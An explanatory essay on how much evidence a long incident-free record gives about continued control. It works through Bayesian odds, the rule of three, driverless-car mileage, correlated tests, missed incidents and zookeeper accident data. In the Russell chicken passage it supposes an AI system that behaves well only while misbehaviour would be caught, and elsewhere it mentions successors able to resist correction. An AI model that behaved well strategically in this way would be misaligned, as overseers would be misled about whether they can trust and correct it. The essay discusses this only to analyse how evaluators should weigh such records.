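# How much a long incident-free record counts as evidence of continued control

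## What does it mean for a clean record to be evidence?

People often trust a dangerous animal, a machine or an AI system because nothing has gone wrong with it so far. Suppose a zookeeper has looked after leopards for twenty years without an injury or an escape. The zoo is about to acquire a tiger, which is larger and stronger, and the director plans to put the same keeper in charge of it because of that record. The director has some reason to do this, since a keeper with a history of maulings would be a worse choice. But it is hard to say how much evidence the clean record provides, and harder to say how much of that evidence carries over from the leopards to the tiger. Engineers face the same problem when they reuse proven software in a new vehicle, and AI developers face it whenever they replace a model with a more capable one.

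### Records, incidents and exposure

The director wants the keeper to have *control*, which here means the ability of the people responsible to predict, correct and stop what a system does. A zoo can't observe control directly, but it can observe *incidents*, events in which harm occurred or control was lost. A *clean record* is a period of use in which nobody observed an incident of the kind that matters. Whether a record is clean therefore depends on which incidents count. A zoo that logs only hospital visits will have a cleaner record than one that logs every scratch and every unlocked gate, even if the animals and keepers are equally safe.

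*Exposure* is a better measure of how much a record contains than years are. It is the number of occasions (hours, trips, tasks) on which an incident could have happened. A keeper who feeds the leopards through a hatch and goes in with them only twice a year has forty such occasions on record after twenty years. The chance of an incident on one occasion is the *failure probability*, written p. Low exposure is one of several things besides good control that can produce a clean record. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots that act in the physical world, adds cautious operators, incomplete reporting and chance. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out what a service history must contain before engineers may rely on it. The requirements are essentially those for any good statistical sample: similar units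 in a typical environment, a log of every failure (which someone must be able to notice), and a log of all the time in use.

The *operating conditions* of a record are the mix of tasks, surroundings and safeguards under which people earned it. In October 2026 a leopard fatally injured a keeper at Beekse Bergen, a safari park in the Netherlands. She had worked there for nearly 40 years, since she was 17 (Daily Voice, *Longtime Zookeeper Killed In Leopard Attack At Safari Park*, 2026). The park's two male Persian leopards had taken shelter from a storm, and it was highly unusual for anyone to enter an indoor enclosure with them (Gore-Langton, *Beekse Bergen zookeeper dies after leopard attack*, 2026). The cause was unclear, and the labour inspectorate opened an investigation. We can't tell from one death whether experienced keepers are safer than others. But if such entries were as rare as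 Gore-Langton suggests, her four decades of service may have included very little exposure to the operating conditions in which she died.

Some records are clean only if *near misses* are not counted. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, by luck or because a safeguard held. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes how NASA officials treated near misses as reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket to a third of its radius. In a test, the seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. He argued that the erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the equipment, even though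 the earlier flights had returned safely.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose there are two hypotheses about the keeper. Either the keeper is in control of the leopards, or the keeper is not and has been lucky. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the record on the odds between them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before taking the record into account, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of its rival. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the record is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' theorem says that P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where H is a hypothesis and E the evidence. Dividing this equation for one hypothesis by the same equation for its rival cancels P(E), so the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied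 by the likelihood ratio. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, the evidence affects the comparison only through the likelihood ratio. A record therefore counts in favour of control only so far as it is more probable under control than under the rival hypothesis.

Suppose, for illustration, that a keeper in control has a 0.1% chance of an incident in any year, and a keeper without control has a 5% chance. If the years are independent, the chance of twenty clean years is 98% (0.999²⁰) for the first keeper and 36% (0.95²⁰) for the second. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7. A director who began at even odds that the keeper was in control should end at 2.7 to 1, or a 73% probability. A director who began at 10% should end at 23%.

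These results depend heavily on the rival hypothesis. The table varies that hypothesis while keeping the 0.1% figure for a keeper in control and starting from even odds.

| Yearly chance of an incident under the rival | Chance of twenty clean years under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Posterior probability of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 85 | 99% |
| 5% | 36% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1% | 82% | 1.2 | 55% |
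| 0.1% until something changes | 98% | 1 | 50% |

So twenty years without an incident nearly rule out a reckless keeper but are only weak evidence against a slightly careless one. They are no evidence against the rival hypothesis in the bottom row, and another twenty years would not change that.

*The Problems of Philosophy* (Russell, 1912) gives an example of the bottom row, in which a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Russell used it to ask whether past regularity gives any reasonable ground for expecting more of the same, or only a habit of expecting it. In the odds form, each feed has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a man who means to eat the chicken feeds it as regularly as one who means to keep it, so the feeding is not evidence of either intention. An AI system could build up the same kind of record by behaving well strategically, only while bad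 behaviour would be caught or would fail.

A lack of incidents is not a sign of danger. Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, argued otherwise in February 1942, when he told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses Bayes' rule to show the error. A secret network might well hold back, but seeing no sabotage is still at least as likely if there is no network. The prior probability of a network is a weighted average of its probability after sabotage and its probability after none, so if sabotage would have raised that probability, the absence of sabotage has to lower it. The size of the drop depends on how likely a network would have been to commit sabotage.

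A reader's comment on that essay compares three hypotheses: there are no saboteurs, there are scattered saboteurs, or there is a disciplined organisation that is waiting. The lack of sabotage favours the disciplined organisation over scattered saboteurs, but not over there being no saboteurs. Similarly, a long clean record can make patient misbehaviour more likely relative to clumsy misbehaviour, while making misbehaviour less likely overall.

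The list of hypotheses may also omit a rival that nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a posterior calculated from a list that may be incomplete is only an upper limit. Suppose the director adds the hidden hazard from the bottom row of the table to the original pair and gives all three hypotheses a prior of one third. After twenty clean years, the probabilities are 42% for control, 15% for the 5% rival, and 42% for the hidden hazard. Without considering the hidden hazard, the director would have put control at 73%.

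### Three inferences from one record

So far the question has been whether the keeper is in control of the leopards, but the director's decision is about a tiger, which requires a different inference. A clean record can be used to predict how the same system will behave under the same conditions, how it will behave under new conditions, or how a different, more capable system will behave. People often confuse these three uses.

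Suppose a woman has cycled to work on a flat route for five years, and her brakes have always stopped her. She has good reason to expect them to work tomorrow. Even this prediction assumes that the brakes have not changed, and it may be wrong if the pads have worn down.

In summer she loads the same bicycle with luggage and rides it down a mountain pass. The brakes are unchanged, but a long descent heats them in a way that her trips to the office never did. Her exposure to long descents is zero, no matter how many times she has commuted.

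Later she buys an electric bicycle with the same model of brake and goes back to the flat route. At twice her old speed, the brakes have to absorb four times as much energy at each stop, and the heavier frame adds more. Although the route and the brake model are the same, her record comes from riding a bicycle that could not go this fast.

Engineers who study self-driving cars make the same distinction. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) say that evidence from failure-free operation belongs to a particular system and the conditions it runs in, and that a change in either puts the evidence's relevance in doubt. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao and colleagues (2020) say that a car's failure rate may change after a major software update or a move to another country. They treat the rates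 before and after the change as separate unknowns, so the old record is evidence about the new rate only through what the assessor believes about how the two are related. Schäbe and Braband hold that even fixing a bug usually makes a component a different one for this purpose, though the engineers who fixed it will normally think it has improved.

An old record still has some value as evidence after something changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise the common practice of either reusing such evidence in full or throwing it away. In their worked example, a car has driven through the winter without failure and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios (short stretches of driving) can then replace about 120 clean summer ones. This reduces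 the testing needed, but the winter record counts for only about an eighth as much as a summer record of the same length, even though the car is unchanged and summer is probably the easier season. The paper leaves changes to the car itself for future work.

The tiger, like the electric bicycle, is a *successor*, a new version or model that replaces one with a record and may be able to do more. Some of what kept the leopard years free of incidents will carry over, such as the keeper's patience and habit of checking gates, but other parts may not. If a tiger can force a door that a leopard could not, the fact that the door held leopards for twenty years is no evidence that it will hold the tiger. Such a tiger has crossed a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a system can do harm, or resist correction, in ways it could not before. A more capable successor also tends to face new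 conditions, because people give it harder tasks and more freedom, which is usually why they wanted it.

### Why the worst outcome matters

The director's decision depends on how bad an incident would be as well as on the probability of control. In the first example that probability was 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that the keeper has a 5% yearly risk of an incident. Weighting the two yearly risks by these probabilities gives a chance of an incident next year of about 1.4%, or 1 in 70, nearly all of it from the hypothesis that the director thinks less likely. That risk is tolerable if an incident means a scratch but not if it means a death, even though the evidence and the posterior are the same in both cases. With a tiger, any given lapse is probably more likely to lead to the worst outcome, so the director would need more confidence than before even if the tiger were no harder to manage.

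The graver the outcome, the smaller p has to be, and short records are very poor at distinguishing one small p from another. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttles had flown 24 times without such a loss. The probability of that record is 79% at the engineers' figure and very nearly 100% at the managers'. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favor of the managers' figure, so the record was almost no help in deciding between two estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand.

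A clean run puts an upper limit on p that falls only as exposure grows, so safety standards require very long runs. Schäbe and Braband cite a requirement of 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure for the least demanding of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. For the two strictest levels, a European railway standard recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience. A single unit would have to run day and night for 34 years to reach 300,000 hours, so in practice the hours have to come from many units at once. Adding them together is legitimate only if the units, and the places where they run, are alike.

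## How much does a clean record prove about a system that does not change?

The limit that a clean run puts on the failure probability p follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the system and its operating conditions stay the same, that every occasion carries the same p, and that the occasions are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the chances on the next. The probability of n occasions without an incident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean run improbable. To find the limit, set the probability of the run to 5% and solve for p:

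(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After n clean occasions, p is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7.

The keeper who went in with the leopards forty times in twenty years can claim, at 95% confidence, only that the chance of an incident is below about 7% per entry, or one in 14. At the same confidence, the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch were consistent with a loss rate of up to 12%. Showing that the rate was as low as the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 would have taken 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for 820 years. IEC 61508 requires 300,000 clean hours at its lowest safety level, which corresponds to a limit of one dangerous failure per 100,000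 hours.

"95% confidence" here means that if p were above 3/n, a run this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that p is below 3/n, because assigning a probability to p requires a prior.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the simplest prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean occasions, Bayes' rule weights each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability it gave to the record. The chance of an incident on the next occasion is the weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

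∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

For the keeper's forty entries, this *rule of succession* gives 1/42, or 2.4%. The figure is about a third of the rule-of-three limit because it is an average over the possible values of p, while the rule of three gives a value that p probably does not exceed. A 95% limit calculated from Laplace's prior nearly matches the rule-of-three limit. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) found in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the distances the two methods require of a driverless car differ by exactly one mile.

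Laplace's prior is a strong and rather pessimistic assumption, although it looks neutral. Before any experience, it puts the chance of an incident on the first occasion at one half, and the chance that p is below 1 in 1,000 at only 1 in 1,000. Few people would believe that of a new set of brakes. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 1. It gives a chance of 1/(2n + 2) for the next occasion, about half of Laplace's figure, and a 95% limit of about 1.9/n. These proportional differences become negligible when the data include many incidents, but with none they remain, however long the record.

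Under Laplace's prior, the chance that the next m occasions will all be clean after n clean occasions is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m equals n, this is about one half, so an assessor who starts with this prior and knows nothing else should give only about even odds that a clean record will last as long again. After twenty clean years, for example, the next year would look fairly safe, but the chance of another twenty clean years would be only about one half.

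### The mileage needed to show that a driverless car is safe

Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

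Demonstrating safety takes the fewest miles when the record is perfect. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have some deaths, and estimating its fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. The hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because they would have fewer deaths from which to estimate the rate. The distances are manageable for more common events. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, about 4 million injury-free miles would show with 95% confidence that a fleet's injury rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety against fatal crashes by test-driving the cars before selling them.

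Ten years later, one fleet has driven nearly the RAND distance. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with a benchmark from police records, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
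|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures support a strong claim about injuries. In the most serious category, Waymo counts 55 fewer crashes than expected from the benchmark, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, even though three is a small number. A fleet with a long-run average of 7.8 such crashes over this distance would have only a 5% chance of three or fewer, and 7.8 is still less than a seventh of 58.

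Reporting differences probably make human drivers look better than they are. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage or injury, while the federal road-safety agency estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. The benchmark corrects for this in the any-injury row but not in the other two. Outside checks matter because Waymo chose the method and published the comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

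The data do not yet support an equally strong claim about deaths. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths and serious injuries, so the roughly three crashes in that category could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones. At the national rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would have a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance and a 20% chance of at most one. To support the RAND claim, a fleet would need about 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 435 million with one. It is reasonable to expect a fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes to have fewer fatal ones too, but this assumes that fatal crashes fall along with serious ones.

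The comparison with the national rate is also rough. That rate includes motorcycles and every type of road, whereas Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, and analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The fleet is also not quite an unchanging system. In July 2026 Waymo was adapting the sixth generation of its driving system to a new model of car, so its miles come from a series of related systems.

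### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Some systems have to be far safer than a car. A common target for flight-critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that equipment meets this target would take three billion hours without such a failure. One unit would need to run for about 340,000 years, or ten thousand units for about 34 years each.

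In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that no practical amount of testing can establish reliability this high, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli separately reached the same conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses their term for such targets, "ultra-high reliability". A design may well meet such a target, but its builders could not learn this from failure-free testing before people had to rely on it, and probably not for decades afterwards.

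One proposed way around the problem is to build the system from several independently written programs. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, they should almost never all fail together. But the failures may be related, because programmers can make the same mistake in the same difficult place. Butler and Finelli argued that the estimate depends on the failures being unrelated, and that testing this assumption would take as long as testing the whole system.

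Another approach is to extrapolate the trend in failures. If engineers fix each fault as it appears, failures should become rarer, and a model fitted to the intervals between them can predict the next interval. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's public test data, which recorded 528 takeovers by human drivers, and estimated the typical distance to the next takeover at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They consider the method useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. The latest change might have made the software much worse, and the model's predictions would not reflect this until the next failure.

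A clean record alone can show that a system meets a modest target. Zhao and colleagues also consider an inspection vehicle on an offshore rig that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this target takes 3,000 clean miles, which a single vehicle could drive in a few months. For the extreme targets, most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the quality of the design and the checks made on it.

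### Conservative Bayesian inference

Combining a record with other evidence requires a prior, and when the record contains no incidents, the answer can depend heavily on which prior the assessor picks. *Conservative Bayesian inference* addresses this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs they can support with evidence, and the method then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable answer.

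In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a company aims to build a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, with a fatality rate of 1.09 per 10 billion miles. From what they know of the design, the assessors are 90% confident that it has succeeded. They might base this confidence, for example, on a simple backup system that can always stop the car and that engineers have verified by conventional methods. They have no opinion on how the remaining 10% is spread over worse rates. They want to support the weaker claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, whose fatality rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles.

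Infinitely many priors fit that one belief, so the method uses the one least favorable to the claim. This prior places the whole 90% at exactly 1.09 per 10 billion, the highest rate the belief allows, because a clean record is least probable there. It places the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where a clean record is as probable as it can be while the claim is false. It places nothing in between, because the claim would be true of a car with a rate in that range. The prior therefore has only two points, and the calculation reduces to the odds form of Bayes' rule.

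The prior odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the record needs a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. The cars reach this ratio after 69 million miles without a death. The table repeats the calculation for less confident assessors.

| Prior confidence that the company met its aim | Likelihood ratio needed | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
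| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |

An assessor who started at even odds would need close to the RAND figure of 275 million miles. Good prior evidence cuts the required distance to a quarter, and weak prior evidence nearly doubles it. However far the cars drive, the method never supports a claim that they are safer than the company originally aimed to make them, because a pessimistic assessor can still place the 90% prior probability exactly at the company's target rate.

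A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. Suppose the assessors, still starting from 90%, want to claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that they need about 190 million miles with a clean record, but 3.9 billion after one death. The most pessimistic assumption is now to put the 90% at the lowest rate the assessors consider possible, where even one death would be extremely unlikely. On that assumption, a car that has killed someone is probably not one of the good ones, because good cars almost never kill anyone.

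### Believing that there may be no fault at all

Software does not wear out, and a simple program might contain no fault that could cause an incident, in which case its p would be exactly zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests basing confidence that a program has no such fault on what share of earlier systems that passed the same checks never showed a safety fault in long use. The assessor should then lower that figure in case the history is incomplete.

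Such a belief greatly changes what a clean record can show. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a formula for the lowest probability that the next m uses will all succeed, given a record and a set of partial beliefs. If the assessor has some confidence that p is zero and no other opinion, the formula gives these results for a future stretch as long as the record.

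| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Lowest probability that the record will last as long again |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |

Laplace's prior gave 50% because it allows no real chance that p is exactly zero. For an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system cannot fail, the worst case is that a faulty system has a p of about 0.7/n. Such a system had a fair chance of surviving the record but could well fail in the next stretch. If the record is ten times as long as the period ahead, the lowest probability of getting through that period without a failure rises from 97% to 99.6%. The assessor can also remain at least 90% confident that the system will never fail, whereas Laplace's prior makes an eventual failure certain.

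This worst case differs from the one for driverless cars, where the pessimist put the bad systems just above the claimed limit. Salako and Muhammad stress that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim, the beliefs, the model and the observations. An assessor therefore cannot pick one pessimistic prior and assume that it is conservative for every question.

Evidence that p is zero must come from outside the record. Someone who can inspect and verify a short program may have grounds to believe this about the program, but a zoo director has no grounds to believe it about a leopard, which can always attack.

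### Trials that are not independent

All of these results assume that each occasion is an independent test, which is often untrue. If a car drives the same easy route ten thousand times, most of those trips repeat a test it has already passed. Ten thousand trips by different cars in one mild winter test the cars in only that winter's conditions.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when an assessor only suspects that test outcomes are connected. Besides p, their model has a second unknown, which is the probability that one failure is followed by another. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the one before. A system with a p of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing the first test, and if it passes that one it passes them all, so a million clean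 results would be no stronger evidence than the first.

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that outcomes tend to cluster in this way, and wants to know whether p is below 1 in 10,000. The table applies the formula in Salako and Zhao to one of the priors they use, under which the assessor starts out 63% confident that p is below that level.

| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are surely independent | Lowest confidence with a 5% doubt |
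|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

With the doubt included, confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero. The fall comes from the likelihood ratio. Even a very good system, with a p of 1 in 100,000, has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests, whereas a bad system passes a million tests almost as easily as one if they all share one outcome. A record that looks too good therefore favours the explanation that the tests could never have revealed a failure. Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary ways this can happen. The tests may be unrepresentatively easy, or the procedure for checking results may be wrong, so that failures go unnoticed.

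The bottom of the table is a worst case that assessors need not believe, but it shows how much of the usual confidence comes from assuming that the tests are independent, which people seldom check. Believing that the system may be fault-free helps here too, because a fault-free system passes every test whether or not the tests are connected. If an assessor is 50% confident that p is zero and has a 5% suspicion that the tests are too closely connected to be informative, their confidence would level off at about 91% (0.50/0.55) instead of sinking to zero.

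In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn that testing is futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence, because good results will eventually count against the system. They also find cases where a record with some failures justifies more confidence than a clean one. An isolated failure followed by successes rules out the extreme case in which every test repeats the previous result, and it proves that the tests can detect failures.

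### Coarse data and missed incidents

Records also differ in how much detail they contain about each event. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether each manoeuvre planned by a self-driving car can go ahead. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. Some logs record which type of failure occurred, while others record only that there was a failure.

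Whether an assessor knows the type of each failure or only the number of failures matters only after the first failure, because a clean record has no failures to classify. After roughly 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, an assessor who knows only the number needs about 10 billion further clean decisions to return to 95% confidence, while one who knows the type needs about 10 trillion. With slightly weaker prior beliefs about each type, no amount of clean operation is enough.

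The cause is the same as in the example of the single death. Good monitors might almost never make one particular kind of mistake, so seeing it once is strong evidence that this monitor is not good. An assessor who does not know which kind of mistake occurred cannot draw that conclusion and ends up too optimistic, even with a method designed for caution. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every combination of types that could have produced the total, and using the lowest. These are again worst-case results, and the enormous numbers come from extreme targets, but a zoo has the same problem if it logs "gate fault" without recording whether the gate stuck shut or swung open.

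Missed incidents do more damage, because they affect a record while it still looks clean. Suppose that people notice only a share d of the incidents that happen, and that each incident has the same chance of being among them. The probability of a *noticed* incident on one occasion is then p × d. The rule of three limits that product to about 3/n, so the limit on p itself becomes:

p ≈ 3/(nd)

For a system with a million uses and no known incident, p is at most about 3 in a million if people notice every incident. If they notice only one in ten, so that d = 0.1, the limit is 3/(1,000,000 × 0.1), or 3 in 100,000. This is ten times as high, and the same as the limit for 100,000 uses when people notice every incident. If p were at this higher limit, the system would have had about 30 incidents in its million uses. People would have noticed three of them on average, but there would still be a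 5% chance that they noticed none.

d cannot be estimated from the record alone, because a safe system and a dangerous one that nobody is watching would both be expected to show no noticed incidents. If d might be close to zero, the formula gives no useful limit. An organisation therefore has to estimate d separately, for example by deliberately leaving some gates unlocked, under supervision, and counting how many the staff report. Road-safety researchers found that about a third of injury crashes are missing from police records by comparing those records with insurance data and telephone surveys.

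Using a single value of d is also a simplification, since people miss some kinds of incident far more often than others. A crash that injures someone is hard to overlook. A needless intervention by a safety monitor is much easier to miss, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether the braking was a mistake. A record may therefore be good evidence about obvious failures but nearly worthless as evidence about those that are hard to notice.

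### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

In the extreme case, an incident kills everyone who could have noticed it, so it never appears in a history that anyone can read. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this makes such catastrophes seem rarer than they are, an effect they called the "anthropic shadow".

If a hundred inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a giant asteroid strike during some period, and one in ten populations survives a strike, then on average 50 planets escape and 5 are struck but survive. Of these 55 surviving populations, only 9% will find a strike in their history, although the true chance of one was 50%.

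The main objection is that survival is itself evidence of low risk. If every incident were fatal, 98 of a hundred keepers with a yearly risk of 0.1% would be alive after twenty years, compared with 36 of a hundred with a yearly risk of 5%. Of these survivors, 73% would be in control of their leopards, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave without allowing for selection. A living applicant's clean record therefore counts for as much as before, even though dead keepers cannot apply.

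The shadow returns if all the keepers face the same unknown risk, because leopards in general are either docile or dangerous. A director who hears only from living keepers, and does not know how many there were at the start, will hear only of clean records in either case. Philosophers disagree about which of these situations humanity's survival resembles, since the answer depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. For a zoo or a fleet of cars, someone who was not in the accident can normally keep count, and the shadow disappears if the count includes the keepers who died.

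## Do experienced handlers of dangerous animals have fewer accidents?

The published data on animal accidents cannot settle whether experienced handlers have fewer of them. Most lists record who was hurt but not how many hours veterans and novices spent with the animals, so the two groups' accident rates cannot be compared. Experience plausibly helps, but the data show only that it does not remove the risk, since animals have killed keepers with decades of service.

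### Who has counted the accidents

Elephant accidents have probably been counted the most, but even those counts are poor. *A review of injuries caused by elephants in captivity* (Gore, Hutchins and Ray, 2006) combined newspaper articles, accounts from zoo directors and keepers, and figures from the European Elephant Group, and found that these sources differed in quality and detail. *The Changing Face of Elephant Management in the United States* (Priest, 1994) gave a total for American keepers killed and noted that nobody had statistics on injuries or near misses. Two campaign groups published longer lists, in Born Free USA's *Dangerous and Endangered* (2022) and PETA's petition to regulators (2015). An elephant keeper runs a private database, elephant.se's *Elephant attacks*. For orcas, the fullest source is the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. SeaWorld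 of Florida, LLC*, a 2012 decision by a federal administrative judge who examined the marine park company's own incident reports.

| Source | Who collected the data | Years | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priest | Zoo staff | 1976–1994 | 17 US keepers killed by elephants |
| Born Free USA | Campaign group | 1990–2017 | 168 elephant escapes, injuries and deaths in North America |
| PETA | Campaign group | 1990–2015 | Over 135 injuries and 17 deaths from captive elephants |
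| elephant.se | Private database | Since 1815 | 255 elephant accidents and attacks, with 170 deaths |
| Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission | SeaWorld | 1988–2009 | 100 reports of orcas behaving unpredictably, 12 of them with an injury or death |

None of these totals separates experienced handlers from novices. They also differ in which events they include. The private database has two deaths for every three accidents, while deaths are only about a ninth of the casualties in PETA's count. Elephants are unlikely to have become six times less lethal, so the database is probably missing most of the injuries.

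Most figures on snakebites come from doctors and poison centres. *Bites by Non-Native Reptiles in France* (2022) covers 218 patients, at least 21 of them professionals such as breeders, pet-shop staff and vivarium workers. *Mobile Zoos and Other Itinerant Animal Handling Events* (2023) cites British records of 321 exotic snake bites in 300 patients over 12 years. Medical papers on big cats tend to describe a single attack. In *Tiger attack at a Japanese safari park*, for example, Fujii, Kikuchi and colleagues (2023) describe a 26-year-old keeper with severe bites to her head and face. They wrote the paper to help doctors treat such wounds, which does not require counting the keepers who were not bitten.

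### The missing denominator

Suppose that zoos record ten maulings in a million hours of work, and that eight of the ten victims are veterans. If veterans worked 900,000 of those hours, their rate was less than half that of novices, at 8.9 maulings per million hours compared with 20. The larger number of veteran victims would therefore not show that experience makes keepers careless. In the table, the ten victims stay the same and only the hours change.

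| Veterans' share of the hours | Veterans' maulings per million hours | Novices' maulings per million hours | Veterans' rate relative to novices' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.9 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 70% | 11.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

The same list of victims is therefore compatible with experience halving the risk, having no effect, or nearly doubling it.

A risk estimate with the wrong denominator can be as misleading as one with no denominator. *Total Numbers and Odds of an Accidental Death in the USA*, by REXANO, an association of exotic-animal owners, puts the odds of being killed by a captive elephant at 1 in 378 million a year, based on 0.81 deaths a year. This spreads the deaths over the entire American population, nearly all of whom never go near an elephant. *Dangerous Jobs* (Toscano, 1997), a paper for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, put the number of elephant trainers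 in the country at about 600. If all the victims were trainers, each trainer's yearly risk would be about 1 in 740.

With so few trainers, the death rate also varies widely from year to year. Toscano calculated that two deaths in a year make a rate of 333 per 100,000, or 68 times that of a typical worker. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that most years have no deaths, which would rank the job among the safest. Chance alone produces swings like these. If trainers faced a constant risk that averaged one death a year, 37% of years would have no deaths and 26% would have two or more. Priest thought the risk was rising because eight of the 17 deaths since 1976 had come in the latest five years. If the risk were constant, eight or more of the 17 would still fall in the last five years about 7% of the time.

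An average of one death a year among 600 trainers also means that a trainer has a 95% chance of surviving a thirty-year career, even if experience makes no difference. A trainer who has lasted thirty years may be very skilled, but survival alone is little evidence of it.

*Challenges in rescuing snakes to protect human lives and promote snake conservation* (2024) reported a survey of about 150 people who remove snakes from homes and other places in Tamil Nadu, India. Half had never been bitten during a rescue, and those who had done the work longest had the most bites. But a person's bite count can only rise over time. A rescuer with one bite in ten years has more bites than a beginner with none in six months, and may still be much less likely to be bitten on the next call.

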